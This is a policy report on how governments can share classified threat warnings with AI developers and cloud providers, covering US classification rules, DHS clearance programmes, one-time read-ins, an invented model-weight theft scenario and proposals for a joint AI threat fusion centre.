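# Security clearances and classified warnings for AI companies in emergencies

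## How governments warn companies about threats known from secret sources

Intelligence services sometimes learn of an attack before it happens, from informants, intercepted messages or the services of friendly states. The target is often a private company whose staff are not allowed to receive secrets. A government can warn such a company in several ways. It can investigate some employees and grant them security clearances, which make them eligible to receive secrets up to a stated level. It can offer an executive a one-time read-in, which is permission to hear a single classified briefing after signing a secrecy agreement. It can work through liaison staff, who are either company employees placed with a government body or officials placed with the company. It can also remove the secrets from a report and send the company the rest.

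Governments and companies have more practice with classified warnings in ordinary cybersecurity than in artificial intelligence. The newer recipients are AI developers, which train the most capable AI models, and the cloud providers that rent them computing power. Warning them is even harder when developers in several countries face the same threat, because the state that holds the intelligence may refuse to share it abroad.

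### What makes information secret

Classification is the system a government uses to mark information as secret and limit who may see it. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that US presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, while Congress has legislated on parts of them. Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in 2009, and the White House's *21st Century Government* reprints it. To classify information under the order, an official with classifying authority must judge that a leak could reasonably be expected to harm national security, and must be able to identify or describe the harm. Information is Confidential if a leak could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The information must also fall into at least one of eight categories. A warning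 to an AI developer could fall into several of these, including intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.

The order's text leans towards openness. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one. But harmless items can become classified if combining them reveals a new connection. For example, a list of AI developers and general advice about stolen passwords are both public, but a government notice that sends the advice to only three developers on the list reveals that the government has singled them out.

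Besides assigning a classification level, agencies can put especially vulnerable material into a compartment, which only a short list of people can read. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access. Obama's order provides for these special access programmes where a statute requires one, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal criteria for access do not protect it well enough. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, decides whether to create programmes for intelligence sources and methods.

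A company employee therefore needs four things before hearing a secret: a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement, a need to know (the person's task requires this particular secret), and a secure room. The first three come from the order's rules on access. The room is needed because an official who passes classified information outside the executive branch must make sure that it gets protection equivalent to what it has inside, and an ordinary meeting room with staff phones on the table does not offer that. Nobody may take classified information off official premises without authorisation. A company that wants to receive or hold classified material as a firm needs a facility clearance, which approves the company rather than its people.

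These conditions suit companies poorly. A chief executive may hold a clearance from an earlier government career, but the engineer who can shut off a compromised account has a stronger need to know and most likely has no clearance.

Obama's order has an exception for emergencies. An agency head or their designee may disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defence of the homeland. The agency must limit how much it discloses and to how many people, and must promptly report the disclosure to whoever produced the information. The information stays classified. It is debatable whether the theft of an AI model qualifies. The theft would not directly threaten life, so an official would have to justify the disclosure as defence of the homeland, and would have to decide quickly.

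### Why services hold back

Intelligence services withhold warnings mainly to protect sources and methods, meaning their informants and the techniques they use to intercept communications. A company can expose a source just by reacting to a warning, even if it tells no one. Suppose an informant is one of five people who know the date of an attack. If the target changes every password the day before, the other four have reason to suspect that someone talked, and the informant may be imprisoned or killed. An adversary who suspects that a channel is being intercepted moves to another, and the service loses what it would have learned from the first about later threats.

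Obama's order gives informants special protection. Officials normally set classified information to expire within ten years, or twenty-five at most, but information that would clearly reveal a human source can stay secret for longer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours more sharing with AI companies but concedes that some intelligence may be too sensitive to pass on because it could expose a source. Agencies could instead share what they know about running secure facilities, which would help but would not alert a developer to an imminent theft.

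Originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it, also restricts sharing. Within the American government, however, an agency may pass on another agency's classified information without asking if the recipients meet the conditions of access and the producer has not marked it as needing prior authorisation. The emergency exception covers even information marked this way.

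The rule is stricter when the information comes from another state. American officials must presume that a leak of such information causes damage, and must protect it at least as well as the state that supplied it requires. If that state has restricted a report to the service that received it, the service must get the state's permission before telling a company, however urgent the threat and whatever clearances the company's staff hold. A service that warned a company without permission might protect it but then receive fewer reports from its partners.

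If the supplying state's protection requirements are light enough, Obama's order lets agencies show the information to people who need to know it, even if they have no clearance and have signed no secrecy agreement. A state that expects its warning to be passed on can make that easier from the start by asking for no more protection than the contents need.

### What goes up and what comes down

Warnings are half of what officials call two-way sharing, in which companies report to governments and governments send threat information back. Companies can report dangerous capabilities they discover in their own models, users who behave suspiciously, and incidents such as break-ins.

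For AI, the idea of organising this traffic goes back to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that draws on interviews with 66 experts. A dual-use capability, in this setting, is an ability of an AI model that poses a serious risk to security or public health and that defenders may also be able to use. The proposal borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice by which researchers report a software flaw privately so that somebody can fix it before criminals hear of it, and it assigns three roles:

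- **Finders** notice the capability. They may be a developer's own testers, outside evaluators such as the organisation METR, independent researchers or government institutes.
- **The coordinator**, ideally a government office, collects reports, sorts them and passes on those that matter.
- **Defenders** can do something about the danger. They include the agencies responsible for a given risk, AI companies themselves, cloud providers and firms that synthesise DNA.

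The purpose is to give defenders time. They have that time only while adversaries don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Adversaries can suddenly gain access to such a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In the proposal's hypothetical example, a developer finds partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the finding and takes it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. The agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws that need patching, and when an adversary attacks with a comparable model a year later, the attack has little effect. This outcome is optimistic because it assumes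 that the owners of old and scattered systems patch them within the year and that nobody steals the model in the meantime.

A shorter version for Congress, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, put the initial cost of a coordinating office at $8 million a year, for between 100 and 1,000 reports. It argued that information about hostile actors and their tactics is important but distinct, and should have its own process, possibly modelled on the existing centres for sharing information about cyber threats. Secret warnings therefore fall outside the proposed scheme. The three roles still apply to them, but an intelligence service is the finder and the AI developer, usually the finder in the 2024 scheme, is a defender. The coordinator then has to handle material that many of the defenders are not cleared to read.

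Governments warn companies in several ways. Officials can brief a company in person, at whatever level of secrecy the listeners' clearances allow. They can send indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or file fingerprint, that a defender can search for. They can also publish an advisory, as CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI did for AI companies on 8 September 2026. It concerned distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and said these companies had drawn billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the advisory gives indicators and tactics,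 including the use of resellers to get round geographic restrictions, and recommends countermeasures such as subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive.

An engineer without a clearance can use all of that, but the warning came late. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said in early 2025 it had been banning accounts it suspected of distillation, and that Anthropic accused three of the six companies earlier in 2026. The agencies also assessed that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, a judgement a company has trouble reaching alone.

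US policy now pushes the government and AI companies to share more information with each other. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Under it, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). In October, a new White House task force reportedly began considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said in an interview that developers must notify the government when problems arise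 (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

AI companies have become targets because a model that is expensive to train can be copied cheaply once a thief has its weights. CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own ends, and that even developing the option to protect some weights against state attackers could take years. Attackers can also get in through staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic had told investors it has been targeted by applicants with false identities and expects more of them. Companies are also sources of warnings, because the first traces of an attack often turn up on their premises or in their logs. In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced a charge against an OpenAI employee in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing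 Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI's own personnel had found the recorder behind a conference-room television, and the authorities had not yet publicly established any foreign government's involvement. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that by late November prosecutors were alleging such an affiliation. These remain allegations, but the company had the first evidence before the possible link to a foreign state emerged.

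### An invented test case

An invented case makes the means of warning easier to compare. An intelligence service in state A learns from a human source that a group will use stolen employee logins to copy model weights from three developers within ten days. One developer is in state A, one in state B and one in state C. States A and B have a security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's classified information, but state C has no such agreement with A.

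The warning contains five separate facts, and some of them point back at the informant much more directly than others.

| Fact | In the invented case | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model weights of three named developers | Little if the group often attacks AI companies; more if only its members have seen the list of three |
| Method | Stolen staff credentials | Little, since many attackers work this way |
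| Time | Within ten days | A good deal, if few members know the schedule |
| Confidence | How far the service trusts a report that rests on one person | The number and kind of sources behind it |
| Source | A person with knowledge of the group's plans | The informant's identity, and perhaps their life |

On the first day, the service can approach the developer in its own country, though the person who controls logins there may have no clearance. It can also send the report to B's government under the security agreement. That agreement requires B to protect the report but does not by itself entitle B to brief a company, and under originator control that decision stays with A. The service has no promise from C to protect the report. But if the three models are of similar strength, the group needs only one of them, so warning only A and B may do little more than send the thieves to C.

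There are four positions on how A should proceed. The first is that governments should sponsor security clearances for company staff ahead of time, either firm by firm or by placing cleared employees of several firms in a joint centre with officials. The second is to remove the secrets and send the remaining text to every firm at risk, using a tear line, which is a line in an intelligence report that separates the secret text above it from text for wider release below. The third is that each government should warn its own firms, so that A informs other governments where it can and B decides what to tell the developer in B. The fourth and most ambitious is to equip an international body to hold states' secrets and alert the developers in A, B and C.

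## The case for giving company staff security clearances

Supporters of clearances argue that a company may not fully act on a warning that comes without reasons. Suppose an official phones the head of security at an AI developer and advises the company to reset every employee's login this week. The reset would lock staff out of their work and might interrupt an expensive training run, so the head of security will want to know who is behind the threat, how the government found out and how sure it is. If the official cannot answer, the company may wait for firmer information or choose a less disruptive measure, because it knows the reset will disrupt work but cannot judge the danger. Supporters therefore want a few trusted people in each company to be cleared well before any emergency, so that someone with authority can hear the full warning, question it and vouch for it to colleagues.

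Cleared employees can improve a warning by asking questions about it. An intelligence officer may not know how a developer stores its model weights or which accounts can access them. If the officer warns that thieves have stolen logins, a cleared employee can ask whether the logins belong to researchers or contractors, and may know that one of those groups cannot access the weights.

Supporters also argue that clearances protect sources. If cleared staff know that a warning came from an informant inside the group, they can choose defences the group will not notice, such as closer monitoring of the servers that hold the model weights. Staff who receive only an instruction might carry it out in a way that exposes the informant. Officials who have no cleared contact at the company may also be tempted to hint at the classified information to someone who has not signed a secrecy agreement.

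The US government has accepted a version of this argument for two decades. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) that clearances let infrastructure companies make better-informed decisions. DHS also acknowledged that the vast majority of what it shares with companies is unclassified. The case for clearances therefore concerns the small number of warnings in which the reason to act is classified.

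### How Homeland Security clears company staff

DHS, the parent department of the cybersecurity agency CISA, has run a clearance programme for critical infrastructure companies since 2006. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power plants and banks, whose loss would seriously harm the country. Most people get a clearance through a government job or a contract that involves secrets. DHS created its programme for people who have neither but who help to protect infrastructure, such as the security manager of an electricity company.

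A candidate must meet at least one of three criteria, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011). Sector leaders qualify, which in practice includes members of the councils through which an industry deals with the government. So do owners and operators of infrastructure, along with senior company officials who have the authority to change how it runs. Subject-matter experts qualify too. The process then runs as follows:

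1. A federal official nominates the candidate. In 2018 the nominators included agencies responsible for particular industries, DHS's own security advisers and industry liaisons, and the National Infrastructure Coordinating Center.
2. The nominator submits DHS Form 9014, which covers the candidate's employer, job, industry and citizenship. In CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, a filing from 2023, the agency added that the nominator must justify the clearance in writing and describe its scope.
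3. A senior official approves the nomination or sends it back. Only after approval does a security specialist ask for the candidate's social security number and date and place of birth.
4. The candidate fills in the government's standard questionnaire for national security positions, gives fingerprints and consents to a credit check.
5. DHS carries out first checks and may grant an interim clearance while investigators complete the full background investigation.
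6. DHS decides on the basis of that investigation and emails the candidate the result.

The programme normally sponsors people for the Secret level. People who receive a clearance sign a secrecy agreement and take training every year. DHS keeps a roster of cleared people and arranges their visits to classified meetings, since the host has to confirm a visitor's clearance before letting them in. DHS gives anyone it turns down a written explanation of how to seek redress, including how to see and correct their records. Taking part is voluntary, and DHS does not pay company staff for their time.

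The criteria fit the argument for clearances fairly well. An unexplained warning fails to persuade the senior official who can order changes, and an expert can ask the technical questions. It would be sensible for an AI developer to have at least one of each cleared.

It is less clear that DHS would treat an AI developer as critical infrastructure. Cloud providers fit more easily, because data centres largely fall under the information technology sector. But Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reports that Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said US policy has no clear, unified approach to data centre security and doesn't settle which agency is responsible for the risks. An official who wanted to nominate a developer's security engineer would have to explain in writing how that engineer's work protects infrastructure.

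### The legal basis

The present system is based on three executive orders and a statute, whose history CISA recounted in its 2023 filing. In August 2010 Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13549, which created a single programme, run by DHS, to govern the classified information that federal agencies share with state, local and tribal governments and with private companies.

In 2013, Executive Order 13636 required DHS to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies and to prioritize infrastructure where a cyber incident could cause a regional or national catastrophe. An AI developer could argue that the theft of its model weights would be catastrophic for national security, though the order long predates weights whose theft could do that much damage.

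In February 2015, President Obama signed Executive Order 13691 on sharing cyber threat information. The order designated DHS's cybersecurity operations centre as a critical infrastructure protection programme, which gave DHS a basis for managing classified cyber information shared with companies.

Congress wrote part of this arrangement into law in 2015. *Title 6, §662* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to make the clearance application process available to infrastructure owners and operators, representatives of industry councils and information-sharing groups, and anyone else the Secretary considers appropriate. The duty applies to Order 13549 or any order that replaces it, so a president cannot end it just by issuing a new one. But the statute only provides access to the application process, not a right to a clearance.

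The Secretary's discretion is the most useful part of the law for AI developers, because DHS could admit their staff to the process without waiting for Congress or the White House to decide whether AI is critical infrastructure.

### How a company gets access

Clearing an employee does not approve the employer. DHS created the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program (CCIPP), based on Executive Order 13691, to address part of this problem. Through the program, DHS shares classified cyber information with certain employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. A company executive signs an agreement with DHS, and the company names a security contact, who must also be eligible for access to classified information. The contact keeps DHS informed about the company and its cleared staff.

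Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* (2020), DHS decides who is eligible for a clearance and takes on duties similar to those of a company's own security officer. A company that expects a classified briefing twice a year can therefore take part without building a security department. CCIPP candidates also use Form 9014, according to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022).

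Getting a facility clearance takes more work. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018) sets out the federal rules. A company cannot apply by itself, so a government contracting office or an already approved company must sponsor it. The company must also need access to classified information to meet a genuine requirement of the US or a foreign government. That need usually comes from a contract for classified work, but the rules also recognise other agreements, including memoranda of understanding. The company must be organised under US law and located in the United States, and its key managers must hold clearances at the same level as the company.

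Officials also check for foreign ownership, control or influence. They ask whether a foreign investor or government could direct the company in a way that might expose secrets, and they consider minority stakes as well as majority ones. If they find such influence, they can accept protective measures, approve the company for a single narrow purpose or refuse approval. A developer with large foreign investors could therefore spend a long time on questions that have little to do with the security of its models.

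Even an approved company needs separate approval to keep classified documents on its premises, and that approval depends on whether it can protect them.

| | DHS private-sector clearance | CCIPP | Facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | A named employee | A company, through certain employees | A company, through its key managers and the staff who need access |
| Usual starting point | A federal official nominates the person | A company executive signs an agreement with DHS | A government office or approved company sponsors the firm for classified work |
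| Storage of secrets | None at the company | None at the company | Only with separate approval |
| Day-to-day security | DHS keeps the roster and arranges visits | DHS, with a cleared contact at the company | The company's own security officer |

The CCIPP leaves out some of the companies that would most need warnings. It covers only companies that do not need to store secrets, have no other contract or agreement that requires access to them, and have no existing approval. A developer that does classified work for the military is therefore excluded and has to rely on its facility clearance.

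Classified contracts may not get clearances to the right employees. When officials review a company that has these contracts, they check that it gives access only to the minimum number of staff needed for the work. The people who build a military version of a model may qualify while the engineer who guards the commercial weights does not. The company also loses its access when it no longer needs secrets for government work, even if foreign intelligence services are still trying to steal from it.

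Agencies could close this gap by writing an agreement with each developer, with the stated purpose of letting the developer receive threat warnings. The definition of an agreement seems broad enough to allow this, but an agency would have to decide that receiving warnings counts as a government requirement.

### How many people, and how long it takes

CISA's published estimates of how many people are nominated for clearances each year give only a rough idea of how many company employees hold them. In 2022 CISA lowered its estimate from 660 a year to 550, based on recent figures. It described the 550 as owners, operators and industry representatives, although the nomination form also covers state, local and tribal nominees. Some submissions may be renewals or changes of employer, and some nominees will have failed to get a clearance.

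The programme is tiny compared with the rest of the clearance system. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, completed about 426,400 investigations for Secret clearances in the 2025 fiscal year. CISA's 550 nominations would be about one for every 775 of those investigations. In 2023 the nomination process took the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees and cost about $300,000 a year.

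If ten AI developers and cloud providers each nominated five people, that would add 50 nominations, less than a tenth of the yearly estimate. Investigating 50 more people would barely add to the national workload. The small office that has to approve and track them is more likely to be the bottleneck.

Clearance investigations have become faster across the government. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that investigations for a Secret clearance took 40 days in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, down from 68, and those for Top Secret took 60 days, down from 157. These figures understate how long clearances take, because they cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases and leave out the stages before and after the investigation. The number of pending cases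 also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000.

The whole process, from initial paperwork to final decision, takes longer. *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (Kyzer, 2025) reproduces a chart from an industry meeting that shows this total rising from 140 to 168 for Secret cases, apparently in days. The chart predates much of the recent improvement. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) also found significant problems with the reliability of federal clearance data. It is reasonable to plan on several months for a new company nominee, though some will wait longer.

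DHS's experience supports the longer estimate. Richard Dejausserand, a DHS director who works on the programme, told a public meeting in July 2026 about a Texas police lieutenant whose clearance had been pending for eight months. The lieutenant belonged to a child exploitation task force and could not take full part in its work. Dejausserand called the clearance process "a hot mess" and said companies were not alone in having trouble, according to the *Meeting Transcript* (2026) of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the classification system.

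### What the cuts left standing

The statute behind the programme remains in force despite the cuts at CISA in 2025 and 2026, and a new executive order renewed the programme's advisory committee in late 2025. DHS was still running training, inspecting secure rooms and discussing improvements in July 2026.

The working relationships look weaker. The Record relayed a report that contracts had lapsed for more than 100 people at CISA's main partnership programme with companies, and that as few as ten contractors might remain. In July 2026, the clearance programme's advisory committee had no CISA member, and nine of its eleven seats for outside representatives were vacant. A developer that asked DHS for help in 2026 would have been dealing with a security office in the middle of a major reorganisation, though none of this proves that DHS has stopped clearing company staff.

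Agencies also disagree about their roles. ISOO's *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that in January Dejausserand described a "significant disconnect" between DHS and the departments of Energy and the Treasury. The Department of Energy had been submitting nominees without a clear policy on who may nominate. The Treasury had asked DHS to pay for clearances although the two departments had no written agreement. The June 2026 security memorandum directs the FBI to seek closer ties with AI companies. If the FBI nominated those companies' staff through DHS, it could face the same questions about who may nominate and who pays.

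Repairs will take time. DHS planned to review Order 13549 during 2026, but ISOO's July *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that officials put off the clearance process itself to a later phase. They chose to start by recruiting committee members and building a web page. The committee's next meeting was due in January 2027.

### Can a clearance arrive in time?

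Supporters argue that companies should start the clearance process early, because critics are right that a clearance takes months while an attack may be days away. A company whose head of security already has a clearance has someone who can receive a classified warning in an emergency.

Lists of cleared staff go out of date, however, because people change jobs, and a clearance that DHS sponsored for one employer needs new paperwork at the next. ISOO (2024) recorded that a DHS review had found more than 750 people across the whole programme who no longer needed their clearances and should have them removed. An AI developer would need to check its list often and keep more than one cleared person on staff, or it might discover in an emergency that its only contact had left for a competitor.

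Interim clearances shorten the wait for people who are already in the process. DHS can grant one after the first checks, including an FBI fingerprint check, without waiting for the full investigation. The Performance Accountability Council estimated, using data from only about half of agencies, that about 80 per cent of workers who undergo vetting across government can start their jobs on a preliminary decision. That estimate concerns permission to start work rather than access to secrets, so it does not show what share of company nominees could get an interim clearance. The council's targets for the end of the 2028 fiscal year still allow 25 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances.

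A one-time read-in is faster than granting a clearance because it skips the background investigation. An authorized official chooses the listener and decides how much to disclose. The briefing usually takes place on government premises. Afterwards the listener must still keep the information secret, but has no standing permission to hear more. American officials used read-ins with bank executives in 2012 and 2013.

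Officials can use the emergency exception in Obama's classification order to share classified warnings with company staff who would otherwise be ineligible to receive them, if they are willing to treat the theft of an AI model as a matter of homeland defence. They may need new approval if the threat changes the next morning.

The best reason to give company staff clearances, rather than rely on emergency read-ins, is that cleared staff can be warned earlier. The emergency exception applies only once a threat is imminent, whereas a cleared employee can hear about a group's interest in model weights months before, when the company can still redesign its defences. For one urgent warning to one executive, though, a read-in seems to achieve most of what a clearance would.

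### Where the briefing takes place

A cleared employee still needs a secure room to hear classified information. Neither of the DHS programmes gives the company a place to store such information, so the employee has to travel.

DHS can offer a network of secure rooms in fusion centres, which are offices across the country where federal, state and local officials share intelligence about threats. Dejausserand put the number of centres with secure rooms at about 87. DHS places its own intelligence officers in fusion centres. An AI developer could agree with the nearest centre in advance on who will telephone, how staff will prove their clearance and how soon they can get there.

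Those rooms are suitable only for material up to the Secret level. A report from a human source may be Top Secret or sit in a restricted compartment, and officials discuss compartmented intelligence in a specially built room known as a SCIF. Company staff have asked DHS how to get access to SCIFs, and DHS plans to publish guidance on arranging visits. The greater difficulty is that the DHS programme normally clears people only to Secret. To brief them on a more highly classified report, the intelligence service would have to downgrade it, arrange a higher clearance or use a read-in. Secret clearances reduce the amount of editing a warning needs, but the most sensitive reports would still need some.

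### The engineer who may not know

After the briefing, the cleared employee knows what the company should do, but the secrecy agreement forbids them to explain it to anyone who lacks either clearance or a need to know. The engineer who can reset the logins may have neither, and the same is true of the board members who would have to approve a costly shutdown and the lawyers who would ask why.

The argument for clearances comes close to undermining itself, because if companies ignore warnings that nobody can explain, engineers might also ignore an unexplained order from the head of security. Supporters reply that colleagues trust one another more than they trust a stranger from the government, and that an engineer will usually follow an urgent instruction from a boss, who has the power to insist. That is plausible for a simple step such as a password reset. It is less convincing when the work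 requires judgement, because an engineer who does not know what the attackers want may search the wrong logs or protect the wrong server.

Companies can reduce the problem by getting clearances for engineers as well. A small cleared team might include the head of security, the person who controls logins and the person responsible for the model weights. Each additional person needs a separate investigation, and some of the best-placed engineers may be foreign-born, which can complicate their clearance. Large technical changes also involve far more people than any company could get cleared.

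Officials can instead settle during the briefing what the cleared person may repeat. They might allow the sentence "reset all contractor logins by Thursday and watch for large transfers from these servers" but withhold the reason. The company could present the reset as a drill or as part of scheduled maintenance. Someone with authority over the intelligence has to approve the wording, preferably before the cleared person leaves the room. But if a sentence is safe for uncleared engineers, officials could often have sent it straight to the company. Clearing someone still helps in those cases, because an insider who knows why the sentence matters can make sure that people act on it.

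In the invented test case, the developer in state A would benefit considerably from having cleared staff in advance. Suppose that A has a programme like the American one, and that the developer's head of security and the engineer who controls its logins both hold Secret clearances. On the first day, the service removes the details that point most directly to the informant, lowers the report's classification to Secret and briefs them in a nearby secure room. They learn that the group has stolen logins, plans to act within ten days and may notice a sudden change. They quietly restrict which accounts can copy weights, then spread the login resets over several days under cover of routine maintenance. If the developer had cleared nobody, even a 40-day investigation would finish a month after the deadline, and the service would have to arrange a read-in or send a warning without the secrets. The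 developers in B and C would gain nothing from A's clearances either way.

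## The case for a joint centre with cleared staff from AI companies

A company whose head of security is cleared through DHS still has to wait for an official to call. By then, government analysts have decided what the intelligence means and whom it concerns. To involve company staff earlier, supporters of a joint centre propose a permanent office where cleared analysts from AI developers and intelligence agencies work on the same material. Company staff would then help discover threats as well as hear about them.

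Supporters of a joint centre start from the fact that the government and AI developers each hold information whose importance they cannot recognise alone. Suppose an intelligence service intercepts a message containing an unfamiliar word. A government analyst might take it for a code name, while an engineer would recognise it as the developer's tool for copying model weights between data centres. The developer may meanwhile have dismissed a few failed logins because it doesn't know that the service has traced the same internet addresses to a foreign group. Neither side would think to share what it has, but an analyst who saw both pieces of information could connect them quickly.

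Staff from several companies working in one office can also spot patterns that a single company would miss. If a foreign intelligence service sends an applicant with a false identity to each of five developers, each developer sees only one odd job application, but staff at the centre could compare all five. Supporters also expect people who work together every week to trust one another more in a crisis, when an official needs to know at once which engineer to ask.

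### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

The most detailed plan is the AI Threat Fusion Center, proposed in July in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). Rebecca Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. She wrote after the government and Anthropic had improvised their handling of a June dispute over the company's Mythos model. She argues that companies and agencies need a standing two-way classified channel, and that existing bodies cannot provide it because they lack the legal authority, the secure computers and enough people with high enough clearances.

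Hersman would start with biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, government and industry have no established way to discuss them, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone make a pathogen therefore has to work largely from theory, without knowing what real attackers are trying to do.

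The centre would have six main tasks:

- share classified and company-sensitive threat data every day, and control who handles it
- write risk assessments that combine technical findings with intelligence, chiefly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- run classified tests of the most capable models with government partners
- give companies a consistent way to report malign or high-risk behaviour
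- judge whether the release of dual-use data would be dangerous
- coordinate and pass on warnings in a crisis

A warning about stolen model weights would fit the last task but might not be an early priority, because Hersman wants the centre to fill gaps left by other bodies and regards cyber threats as better covered than biological ones. She does include evidence of foreign targeting in the information that companies would share. Making theft prevention the centre's main purpose would still mean broadening its initial remit.

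Companies would supply only information relevant to threats: evidence of targeting, patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what models can do, and questions about hazardous information. Hersman excludes proprietary information and logs that identify users. In an emergency, officials would press for exceptions, because if they believe someone is building a weapon, they will want a name. They would have to get it through another legal route, or the centre would become the surveillance channel Hersman is trying to avoid.

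Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow, and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. The centre would therefore have a core of cleared experts, bring in others through one-time read-ins, and keep the most sensitive material in separate compartments. She considers it neither realistic nor appropriate to share secrets widely within the companies. Other employees would receive the text below a report's tear line, which is edited to remove secrets, and the centre would lower the classification of material over time. So even this plan, the most ambitious version of the clearance position, relies on removing secrets. Its advantage is that a company engineer could help write the edited text and insist on keeping the detail that colleagues need.

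Companies and agencies would govern the centre together so that information travels both ways. Firewalls would stop agencies from using the shared data to punish companies through regulation or law enforcement, and legal protections would reduce the liability of companies that take part in good faith. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence and would stay separate from domestic policing. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, where American agencies pool intelligence about terrorism under written rules that protect information about Americans.

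Export controls and competition law complicate the plan. Export controls can make it a crime to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon, so a developer that discovers something alarming may find it safer to say nothing. Under competition law, an exchange of information among leading rivals can look like collusion. Hersman would have the centre pool anonymised data and keep companies from exchanging it directly. She also cites a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for well-designed sharing. She concedes that the export rules may need a change in the law.

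Hersman favours a network over a single organisation run jointly with other countries, which she rejects as too complex and slow to negotiate. The American centre would build on the link between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, and Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as on the wider international network of such institutes. It could later work through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

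The British link, which would be the easiest to build on, came under strain two months after she wrote. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. OpenAI had been building its own ties. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the company began briefing Five Eyes members in April to get them vetted and signed up for a model designed for cybersecurity.

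### Proposals that build on existing offices

A new centre would need a home, staff, secure computers and perhaps new law. Other proposals would require less. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bring together the government's information about AI risks. The office would collect classified intelligence, while CAISI gathered reports from companies and outside evaluators. The office would then send warnings at several classification levels to industry and to officials responsible for AI in federal agencies.

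This could start sooner, since both offices already exist. But company staff would have no permanent place in the fusion point. They would send reports to CAISI and receive warnings from the intelligence office, and government analysts would still have to work out what an intercepted word meant without their help. Rosen and Covino propose a council that could call on a reserve of cleared specialists at short notice when an incident became severe enough. In the test case, those specialists would help only if somebody had already recognised the theft plot as serious.

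CSET proposes building on bodies that companies already use. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has run exercises on AI incidents, could share more intelligence with AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could be a single point of contact for the security agencies. More ambitiously, the industry could set up an information sharing and analysis centre, like those that banks and power companies use to exchange cyber threat information. These options would be cheap, but the cuts at CISA have weakened the option of using the Collaborative, and an industry association would still need cleared staff to receive classified information.

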